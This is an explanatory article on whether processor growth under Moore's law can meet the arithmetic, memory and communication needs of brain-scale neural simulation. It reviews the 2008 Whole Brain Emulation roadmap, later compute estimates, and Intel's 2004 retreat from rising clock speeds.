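# Can Moore's Law Supply the Computing Power for Brain-Scale Simulation?

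## Brain-scale simulation and the two ways processors became faster

A brain-scale simulation is a computer model with about as many neurons and synapses as the whole brain of a mammal, such as a mouse or a human. Neuroscientists build these models to run experiments they could not do on a living animal, and some researchers hope that a faithful enough model would reproduce the workings of a particular brain. Simulating every neuron separately takes a great deal of arithmetic and memory, as well as a fast network to carry signals between processors. The memory is needed to store the connections between neurons. For decades people expected Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to supply all of this. Whether it can depends on what the simulation has to compute and on which aspects of processor performance have been doubling.

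### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell with a voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage rises far enough, the cell emits a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the cell's fibre to other neurons. A synapse is the contact point between two neurons, and most large models describe it with two numbers, a weight and a delay. The weight is how strongly an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and the delay is the time between the spike's emission and its effect. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) gives delays from under 0.1 milliseconds to over 10, depending on distance. A mammalian neuron typically has several thousand incoming synapses, sometimes more than ten thousand. It emits only one or a few spikes per second, so nearly all the connections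 are idle at any given moment.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but both figures are less certain than their frequent use suggests. The neuron count comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same counting technique on the brains of five elderly women and found 61 to 73 billion. For synapses, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, which puts the usual figure at the very bottom, and estimates that the neocortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) alone has 164 trillion. The synapse count matters more than the neuron count when sizing a computer, because synapses outnumber neurons a thousandfold or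 more and take up much of the memory.

An adult mouse has 63 to 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth as many as a human brain. Only about 8.6 million of them are in the neocortex. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* calculates the number of synapses there, about 88.7 billion, by multiplying a measured density (0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre) by the neocortex's volume (123.2 cubic millimetres).

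### One step of a simulation

A simulation moves through time in small steps. In each one the program does four things:

1. It updates the voltage of every neuron, using the previous voltage and whatever input has arrived since.
2. It finds the neurons whose voltage has reached the firing threshold.
3. It sends word of each spike to the processors that hold the receiving neurons.
4. It looks up the synapses that each spike passes through and, when a synapse's delay has run out, adds that synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's input.

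That input changes the voltages, some neurons fire, and the loop starts again.

Updating a voltage takes an equation. The standard simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, take as the reference point for more elaborate neuron models:

τ dU/dt = −(U − U_rest) + R I(t)

Here U is the neuron's voltage, dU/dt is the rate at which it changes, and U_rest is the voltage at which it settles when there is no incoming current. I(t) is the incoming current, R is the electrical resistance of the membrane, and τ (tau) is the time constant, which sets how slowly the voltage responds. The equation follows from treating the membrane as a resistor and a capacitor in parallel, as in the tutorial *Integrate and Fire Model* (2023), so τ is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. The term −(U − U_rest) is the leak, which pulls the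 voltage back towards rest more strongly the further it has moved away. The term R I(t) is the effect of the incoming current.

The equation does not produce spikes, so modellers add a rule. When U reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets U to a lower value, often holding it there for a refractory period of a few milliseconds. The model omits the electrical events that make up a real spike, which is one reason it needs so little computation.

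Another reason is that the equation has an exact solution between spikes. If the input stays constant over a step of length Δt, then

U(t + Δt) = U_rest + R I + (U(t) − U_rest − R I) e^(−Δt/τ)

The exponential factor never changes, so the program can calculate it once, before the run. After that, each step takes only a few multiplications and additions. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the factor is about 0.99, and the voltage moves about one per cent of the way to its target in each step.

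NEST, a widely used open-source simulator that Pronold and colleagues work on, updates every neuron at the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. It updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there, as its developers explain in a companion paper, *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck: Parallel sorting and refactoring* (2021). If a neuron fires three times a second, each of its outgoing synapses is updated three times instead of 10,000, a reduction of more than 99.9 per cent. This sets brain simulation apart from most work on supercomputers. *CORTEX* (2024), which describes a simulator for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, contrasts it with fluid dynamics, where the whole grid is updated at every step.

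The drawback of this saving is that the few synapses in use are scattered through memory in practically random order, so a processor can spend much of its time waiting for their data.

Delays, on the other hand, make the programmer's job easier. No spike can take effect before the shortest delay in the network has passed, so processors can work independently for that long before they exchange spikes. In the test network of Pronold and colleagues, every delay is 1.5 milliseconds, and processors exchange spikes once every 15 steps. In the benchmarks of the review *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, networks with delays of 1.5 milliseconds ran significantly faster than the same networks with delays of 0.1 milliseconds. *CerebroSim* (2026), a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, also uses the delay period, sending spikes while the processors continue computing.

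### The slowdown factor

The slowdown factor is the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, call it the real-time factor and write it as

q = T_wall / T_model

where T_wall is the time on the clock on the wall and T_model is the time that passes inside the model. A value of 1 is real time. At a value of 100, an hour of learning takes a little over four days to simulate, and many of the processes that interest neuroscientists do unfold over minutes and hours.

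To run in real time, the simulation must finish each step, including its communication, within 0.1 milliseconds. On SpiNNaker, a computer built for spiking networks, each 200-megahertz core has 20,000 clock cycles per step, according to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019). A 3-gigahertz core would have 300,000.

### Size is not fidelity

"Brain-scale" describes only the size of a model. A network of 86 billion identical neurons with random wiring would qualify, though it would not resemble any particular person's brain. Emulation is a more demanding term. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 definition by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, count a model as a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, whether or not it produces them by the same processes. An emulation must match the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen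 level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary will most likely produce a made-up answer, because the model doesn't reproduce any part of the brain that held the memory.

Emulation also needs data that nobody has for a mammal. As of September 2025, complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses existed only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Builders of mouse and human models have to infer most of the wiring from statistics, however much computing power they have.

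The hardware needed for a simulation depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. The leaky integrate-and-fire model is a point neuron, which has no spatial extent and represents the whole cell with a single voltage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of the membrane's ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and channels, with current flowing between them. It can therefore reproduce events that a point neuron cannot, such as a local spike in one branch. Some modellers think two to five segments are enough for many purposes. Others use hundreds or thousands, and the computation per neuron grows roughly in proportion to the number of segments.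 How many are necessary is an open empirical question, so the size of the required computer is also uncertain.

### Transistors, clocks and cores

A processor is made of a very large number of transistors, which are microscopic electronic switches, and a clock signal keeps them in step. The clock speed is the number of basic steps the processor takes each second; a 3 gigahertz processor takes three billion. A core is a processing unit that can run its own stream of instructions, and a modern chip has from a few cores to several hundred.

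The common measure of arithmetic speed is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is, for example, the addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A petaflops is 10^15 of these per second and an exaflops is 10^18. A machine's peak performance is the number of cores times the clock rate times the operations each core completes per tick, so a chip with 100 cores at 3 gigahertz, each completing 16 operations per tick, has a peak of 4.8 × 10^12 FLOPS. Sustained performance is the rate a given program achieves, which can be far lower if the program keeps waiting for data on synapses scattered through memory.

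The multiplication also shows that a chip can gain speed in two ways: its clock can tick faster, or it can do more per tick. For a long time both happened together, and people came to use "Moore's law" for either. Strictly, the law concerns only the number of transistors. The faster clocks came from Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors can switch faster at a lower voltage, so that the power used per unit of chip area stays the same. While the rule held, clock speeds also doubled roughly every two years, writes Ian Fisk, a computing specialist at the Flatiron Institute, in the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law*. Around 2005 clock speeds levelled off because faster chips would have run too hot, but transistors kept shrinking. Engineers used the extra transistors for instructions that do more per tick, quicker access to memory, and more cores.

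These gains are very unequal for someone running a program. A faster clock speeds up any program, as long as the data arrive in time. More cores help only if the programmer can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in strict order, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

The work of simulating a brain can be split across neurons but not across time steps. Within a step, each neuron's update depends only on its own state and the spikes that have reached it, so a thousand cores can update a thousand neurons at once. But the steps must run in order, and reaching the end of one simulated second takes 10,000 of them. Extra cores therefore suit weak scaling, which means using more processors to run a larger model in the same time. Strong scaling, which means using more processors to run the same model faster, is harder. As each core's share of neurons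 shrinks, the computing time per step falls, but the time for exchanging spikes does not fall with it. A faster clock would shorten the computing in every step without redividing the work, but clock speeds stopped rising around 2005.

Running a simulation 1,000 times slower than real time cuts the arithmetic rate it needs to a thousandth. It does not reduce the memory needed, because 100 trillion synapses with a four-byte weight each fill 400 terabytes at any speed. The level of detail affects the total most, and published estimates for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS depending on the level chosen. Whether Moore's law can supply enough computing therefore depends on how much arithmetic, memory and communication a model needs at a given size, slowdown factor and level of detail.

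## The 2008 roadmap: how many operations a simulated brain needs

In May 2007, a group of neuroscientists, computer scientists and brain-scanning specialists met in Oxford for two days to work out what emulating a human brain would require. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussions into a roadmap that estimated the computing power needed and when it would become affordable. They multiplied the number of things a model must track by the operations per update and the updates per second, then extrapolated computer price trends to find when that much computing power would cost $1 million.

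### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, which they adapted from a scheme that John Fiala, one of the participants, proposed at the workshop. They gave no arithmetic for levels 1 and 2, which treat the brain as a set of connected modules, or for level 11, which covers quantum interactions between molecules. Their figures for the other eight describe a human brain running in real time:

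| Level | What the model tracks | FLOPS | Memory (terabytes) | Memory affordable | Processing affordable (supercomputer trend) | Processing affordable (ordinary-computer trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | by 2008 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels and voltages in each compartment | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
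| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2034 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2038 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes sit | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2043 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2069 | 2111 | 2201 |

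The often-repeated range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS covers levels 3 to 9. Level 4 uses point neurons, and level 5 uses multi-compartment neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that level 5 would need 10^15 compartments, or 10,000 per neuron, each requiring 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10^22 FLOPS. Level 6 uses ten times as many compartments and adds a hundred kinds of molecule, which raises the total to 10^25.

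The Roadmap contains two numerical errors. For level 4 it lists 10^15 connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19, not the printed 10^18. The printed total would be right for 10^14 connections, the usual count for a human brain. An appendix of alternative estimates also lists 1.12 × 10^28 bits of storage for a model with 10^15 compartments and 14 bytes per compartment, when the correct product is 1.12 × 10^17. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the range for storage, so their report makes the uncertainty about memory look much greater than the Roadmap's assumptions justify.

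Nobody at the workshop could say which level an emulation needs. In an informal poll, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

### From operations to years

To date each level, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted exponential curves to past prices and performance and read off how long a tenfold improvement took. Memory per dollar improved tenfold every 4.8 years. For processing they used two rates: 6.4 years for ordinary computers and 3.7 for supercomputers. The date then follows from

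t = t₀ + D × log₁₀(F / F₀)

where F is the arithmetic rate the model needs, F₀ is the rate that the budget buys in the starting year t₀, and D is the time for a tenfold improvement. In 2007 a million dollars bought about 2.3 × 10^12 FLOPS of ordinary computing. Reaching 10^18 takes 5.6 tenfold steps of a little under 6.4 years each, which ends in 2042.

Doubling every two years means growing tenfold every 6.6 years, so the slower rate is close to Moore's law, assuming engineers keep turning extra transistors into useful arithmetic. The faster rate has a weaker basis because it comes from the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers that doesn't record prices. Those machines got faster partly because their builders put more processors into each one, which cost more money. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless applied this 3.7-year rate to performance *per dollar*, starting from a single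 machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which delivered about one petaflops for roughly $100 million.

The dates in the supercomputer column are also too early for the $1 million budget in its heading. They fit the Roadmap's own formula only for a budget of about $100 million. With $1 million, level 4 would move from 2019 to 2026 and level 5 from 2033 to 2041.

Because the trend is exponential, such mistakes change the dates relatively little. If the brain needs ten times more arithmetic than expected, the date moves by only four to six years, and Sandberg and Bostrom used this to defend very rough estimates. They also calculated that a billion-dollar project could start 11 or 19 years earlier than a million-dollar one, depending on the trend. All these dates depend on the exponential growth continuing. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a 2004 study in which Erik DeBenedictis expected heat to become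 the main obstacle and put the eventual ceiling for the technology of the time between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. Level 5 needs 10^22, so the dates from level 5 downwards assume that some successor to conventional chips will arrive. The Roadmap lists several candidates, from optical computing to molecular electronics, none of which was ready.

They were fairly confident about hardware but more cautious about how much biological detail an emulation needs. If level 5 is detailed enough, they wrote, emulation of a full human brain should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

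### Moravec, Kurzweil and IBM

The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a far lower figure ten years earlier by ignoring individual neurons. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second. He expected supercomputers to exceed that speed within a decade and machines costing about $1,000 to reach it in the 2020s.

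Moravec's calculation assumes that a cubic millimetre of cortex does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina, which nobody has shown. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate rose from 10^13 instructions per second in the 1980s to 10^14 when he scaled by volume instead of by the number of neurons. He was estimating the requirements of efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, rather than those of a simulation. His total leaves about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one.

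Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix lists a 1999 estimate by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16 for reproducing the brain's function and 10^19 for a model with neuron-level detail, so he too thought the more detailed simulation would need far more computation.

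IBM based its forecast on a simulation it had already run. In November 2009 its researchers and a colleague from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing with a simulated network they described as larger than a cat's cortex. It had point neurons, synapses that changed with learning, and a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. According to the project's leader, Modha (2009), the largest version was about 4.5 per cent of the size of the human cortex and ran 83 times slower than real time, on a machine with 0.5 petaflops and 144 terabytes of memory. Scaled up proportionally, a real-time simulation of the whole human cortex would need 3.2 petabytes of memory (144 terabytes / 0.045) and 0.92 exaflops (0.5 petaflops × 83 / 0.045). Modha rounded these up to 4 petabytes and a little over one exaflops, extended the growth curve of the fastest supercomputers,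 and concluded that a near-real-time simulation at human scale might become possible in 2019.

"Human scale" here meant about 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses, the figures in Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*. That is roughly a human cortex, not a whole brain. A separate Scientific American commentary objected that a simulation on such a machine would at best resemble a baby's brain, because a brain is more than the sum of its parts. Modha did not claim otherwise, and pointed out that the cat-scale network did not chase the rat-scale one and that neuroscientists did not know how to wire up a system that thinks.

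### How the forecasts fared

The supercomputers Moravec predicted arrived on time. Roadrunner passed a petaflops in 2008, ten years after his paper and with ten times the speed he thought necessary. Instructions and floating-point operations are different units, but the tenfold margin is large enough to cover the difference. Roadrunner did not lead to a machine with human abilities, but Moravec had not expected it to, since he doubted that anyone would use such an expensive computer to imitate a person. His prediction of a cheap machine is harder to judge. The chips in Colossus, a cluster that xAI built for training AI models, each have a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, but they sell for tens of thousands of dollars, not $1,000. They also reach that rate only with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 64-bit numbers used to rank supercomputers. By 2004 Moravec was giving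 the date as about 2030, which has not yet passed.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer that came into service in 2024, runs at 1.74 exaflops. This is nearly ninety times Kurzweil's 1999 figure, but only about a sixth of his estimate for neuron-level detail.

Supercomputers reached an exaflops in the 2020s, a few years later than IBM had forecast. El Capitan, with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, exceeds Modha's requirements for both speed and memory. The human-scale simulation had not appeared by 2019. IBM did go on to simulate larger networks, and one run that Modha reports had 65 billion neurons, more than three times the number in his human-scale target. But it had only 16 trillion synapses, 8 per cent of the target, which is about 250 per neuron instead of thousands. It also ran 388 times slower than real time.

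El Capitan can also be compared with the Roadmap's two trends in performance per dollar. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a machine of this class, or about 2.9 × 10^9 FLOPS per dollar. Roadrunner offered about 10^7, so performance per dollar improved about 280 times in sixteen years, or tenfold every six and a half years. The prices are approximate and ignore inflation, but this rate is very close to the Roadmap's rate for ordinary computers and much slower than its rate for supercomputers. If performance per dollar had improved tenfold every 3.7 years, $600 million would have bought about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPS in 2024, or 75 times what El Capitan delivers.

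The 2019 date for level 4 was too early, because an exaflops came later and cost several times more than the $100 million that the date assumed. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory also fall short of the 8 petabytes listed for that level, partly because memory has grown more slowly than processing. The level 3 date on the slower trend has held up well. At El Capitan's price per operation, a million dollars bought about 3 × 10^15 FLOPS in 2024, compared with the 10^15 that the table listed for 2023. On the same slow trend, a billion-dollar project could afford level 5 in the late 2040s. This barely meets the Roadmap's "before mid-century", and only if prices keep falling as they have.

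### Later estimates

The most thorough attempt to narrow the range since 2008 is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might perform the tasks people can. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods:

- adding up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities;
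- scaling up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already imitate, as Moravec did;
- setting an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit;
- inferring computation from the amount of information that neurons send one another.

He used the mechanistic method to estimate a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 per cent.

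Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 is a thousand times lower than the Roadmap's figure for level 4, but the two do not contradict each other, because Carlsmith asked how much computing would match what a brain can *do*. A program may match it with less computing by using a different method that does not model neurons at all. For someone who wants to simulate a brain, his estimate is useful mainly as a warning that matching a brain's abilities and simulating its mechanisms take different amounts of computing.

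Zanichelli and colleagues specified two simulation models and counted the operations in each. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and then decays after each spike. In the more complex one, every neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and every synapse has a store of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers.

Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and updates at every time step, they found that a single modern graphics processor could supply the arithmetic to simulate the brain of a worm or a fruit fly, and a fairly small cluster could supply enough for a mouse. A human brain would require a very large cluster, but systems such as Colossus could supply enough arithmetic. Its 100,000 chips have a combined theoretical peak of over 10^20 operations per second.

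These counts leave out the time a real program spends waiting for data. The more complex model is also not an upper limit, because it omits glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the chemical signals that adjust whole regions at once, and all long-term changes in synapses. Without those synaptic changes, the simulated brain could not form new memories.

### A worked example

How much the modelling choices matter is easiest to see in the arithmetic for one human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, running in real time:

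| Part of the work | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons | 86 billion × 4 to 40 per millisecond × 1,000 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 86 billion × 5 × about 1,000 per millisecond × 1,000 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Synapses, all updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^14 × 10,000 × at least 1 | at least 10^18 |
| Synapses, updated only when a spike arrives | 10^14 × 1 spike per second × at least 1 | about 10^14 |

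A simulation with integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses updated at every step needs at least 10^18 operations, less than one per cent of them for the neurons. Updating the synapses only when a spike arrives reduces the total to between 4 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^15, most of it for the neurons. With this change, a simulation could use the far more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and still need fewer operations than the simple model that updates every synapse at every step.

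The same choice explains a mismatch inside the Roadmap. Its chapter on simulators gives a formula for the cost of one simulated second in which each neuron is updated at every step but synapses cost something only when spikes pass through them:

cost = c_U × N / Δt + c_P × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, Δt the time step, F the firing rate, p the number of synapses per neuron, and c_U and c_P the number of operations needed for one neuron update and one spike delivery. With 10^11 neurons, 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per neuron per second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each term comes to 10^15 events per second. At ten operations per event, the total is 2 × 10^16 operations per second, one-fiftieth of the figure for spiking neurons in the Roadmap's table. The table's figure is higher because it includes operations for every connection a thousand times a second, even when the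 connection is inactive.

Spike-driven updating does not always reduce computation so much. Zanichelli and colleagues note that in densely connected networks with high spike rates, tracking so many events can cancel the saving. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are difficult to update this way because their voltages and channels change continuously, so in the more complex scenario the method reduces the work only for synapses. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the total falls by several orders of magnitude. Chips designed to compute only when spikes arrive apply the same idea in hardware.

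Actual simulations differ just as much. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million six-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer, and needed 5,942 seconds of computing for one second of activity. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the machine's 11.5 teraflops (a teraflops is 10^12 FLOPS) by the number of synapses and report 1,045 FLOPS for each. But the simulation ran almost 6,000 times slower than real time, so running it in real time would have required about 6 million FLOPS per synapse. The same calculation for IBM's 2009 network of point neurons gives about 5,000, which is less than a thousandth as much. The programs and machines also differed, so the level of detail in the neuron models cannot account for the whole gap.

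Moving from level 4 to level 5 in the Roadmap multiplies the number of operations needed by 10,000, and moving on to level 6 multiplies it by another 1,000. Ten years of hardware growth provides much less than either increase. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 per decade, and the price per operation fell by a factor of about 35 per decade between Roadrunner and El Capitan. The fastest machines became about a hundred times faster per decade over that period, partly because budgets grew. Going from the lowest to the highest level that most of the workshop's participants considered sufficient delays the expected date by 25 years on the faster trend and by 45 on the slower one.

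## Intel's cancelled processors of 2004 and the end of rising clock speeds

Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 forecasts on the falling price of computation, which continued to fall. But clock speeds had levelled off before their workshop met. This became public in 2004, when Intel, the world's largest chip maker, cancelled two processor designs in May and its fastest planned Pentium 4 in October.

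### What Intel cancelled

Two years earlier, in February 2002, the New York Times had run a report by Markoff titled *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (2002). Intel had reached 2 GHz in August 2001. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, an essay for programmers, Sutter (2004) calculated that Intel would have had a 10 GHz chip by early 2005 if clock speeds had kept rising at the rate of those years. He dated the break in the trend to the beginning of 2003.

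In May 2004, Intel cancelled two single-core processors, Tejas, the planned successor to the then-current Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a similar processor for servers. Intel had already moved their engineers to other work and planned to switch most of its processors to two cores by 2005, according to *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, a news report of the time. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that the change brought Intel's dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months.

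Intel gave more than one explanation. A spokesman told IT World Canada that the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that dual-core chips made more business sense. Paul Otellini, Intel's president, was more open about the heat. He said in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* that without the change "we would have run into a power wall", and that nobody could ship a desktop processor that used 150 watts. Gordon Haff, an outside analyst, thought Intel could probably have solved the engineering problems but had found an easier alternative. The two explanations are compatible, since a hotter chip also costs more to power and cool.

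In September Otellini told developers that the industry was moving from counting the chips in a computer to counting "how many computers in a chip". He also promised that Intel would keep raising clock speeds (Otellini, 2004, *Keynote Transcript*). Five weeks later Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4, which it had already postponed from late 2004 to early 2005. The fastest model would stay at 3.8 GHz, and Intel would double its cache, the small fast memory on the chip, from one megabyte to two. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that a spokesman gave no specific reason, though an analyst blamed power and heat. Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores* reports that Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologised for the cancellation in front of 4,000 people at an industry conference.

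The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) predicted that Intel would still pass 4 GHz in 2006, but Intel did not. The next version of the Pentium 4 stopped at 3.8 GHz despite its smaller transistors, and the design that replaced it ran at 3 GHz.

### Where the heat comes from

Most of the power a processor uses goes into switching its transistors. Engineers calculate this dynamic power as

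P = a C V² f

where C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. The activity factor, a, is the share of the circuits that switch in an average clock cycle. Each switch charges or empties a small capacitance. Voltage enters as a square because a higher voltage moves more charge and also puts more energy into each unit of charge. Halving the voltage therefore cuts the power to a quarter.

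Dennard scaling comes from a 1974 paper in which Robert Dennard and colleagues calculated the effect of shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of k, k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Each transistor's capacitance falls by a factor of k because the wires are shorter, and it can switch k times faster. The table compares this with keeping the voltage fixed, which Dennard's rule excludes.

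| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 |
| Clock speed | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² |

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) calculates power per unit of area under Dennard's rule by multiplying the four changes: k² × 1/k × k × 1/k² = 1. If the voltage stays fixed, the last factor drops out and the product is k².

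k is typically 1.4 for each generation of chips. Under Dennard's rule, a new generation had twice as many transistors running 1.4 times faster but became no hotter. If the voltage stays fixed, the heat doubles every generation, so a 100-watt chip would become an 800-watt chip of the same size after three generations. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 130 watts as the physical limit for cooling a processor with air, and even approaching that limit requires large metal heat sinks and fans.

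Intel's chips had never followed the rule exactly. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012), in *CPU DB*, compared 790 processors and found that manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts for years because other components used it. When the voltage did start falling, it fell only with the square root of transistor size. Between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4, transistor dimensions shrank by a factor of 16 and voltage by a factor of about four, while clock speed rose 200-fold. By the power equation, heat per unit of area should also have risen 200-fold. It rose only about 32-fold because designers found ways to reduce power use, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

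Clock speeds rose as far as they did partly because engineers used longer pipelines. A pipeline divides the handling of an instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and shorter stages allow a faster clock. The 80386 had two stages, and the last Pentium 4s had more than thirty. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that faster transistors alone would have brought processors to only about 500 MHz by 2012. But long pipelines use a lot of energy. Each stage also does less work, so a processor with twice the clock speed is not necessarily twice as fast. With the Pentium 4, this method had about reached its limit, just as lower voltages were becoming harder to achieve.

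### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. To switch quickly, it needs a supply voltage well above that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too. But some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that holds the rest back. Lowering the threshold lowers this barrier, so more current leaks through.

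Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold is at least

S = (k_B T / q) ln 10

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is about 60 millivolts. In an ideal transistor, lowering the threshold from 600 to 300 millivolts would raise the leakage 100,000 times. A chip running at 80 degrees Celsius is worse off, with a limit of about 70 millivolts. The formula does not contain the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor cannot improve on it.

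Slides from the National Research Council (2011) put the minimum threshold voltage at 200 to 300 millivolts. This limit also kept the supply voltage from continuing to fall, and it has stayed near one volt. Designers accept some leakage in exchange for speed; Danowitz and colleagues put leakage at around 30 per cent of dynamic power in a well-balanced design.

A second kind of leakage added to the problem in 2004. Current escaped through some transistor layers that were only five or six atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times report. It quotes Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, saying "Classical scaling is dead". Manufacturers later reduced this leakage with better insulating materials, but those materials did not remove the 60-millivolt limit.

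### Clock speeds from 1979 to 2026

| Year | Intel desktop processor | Highest clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 8088 | 5 MHz |
| 1985 | 80386 | 16 MHz |
| 1993 | Pentium | 66 MHz |
| 2001 | Pentium 4 | 2 GHz |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 GHz |
| 2026 | Core Ultra 7 270K Plus | 5.5 GHz |

Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, reported that processor clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold in the 25 years before the cancellation. From 1985 to 2004 they rose almost 240-fold, doubling about every 2.4 years. At that pace, desktop processors would have passed 2,000 GHz by 2026. Instead, the fastest chip in the table has only 1.6 times the clock speed of the 2004 Pentium 4.

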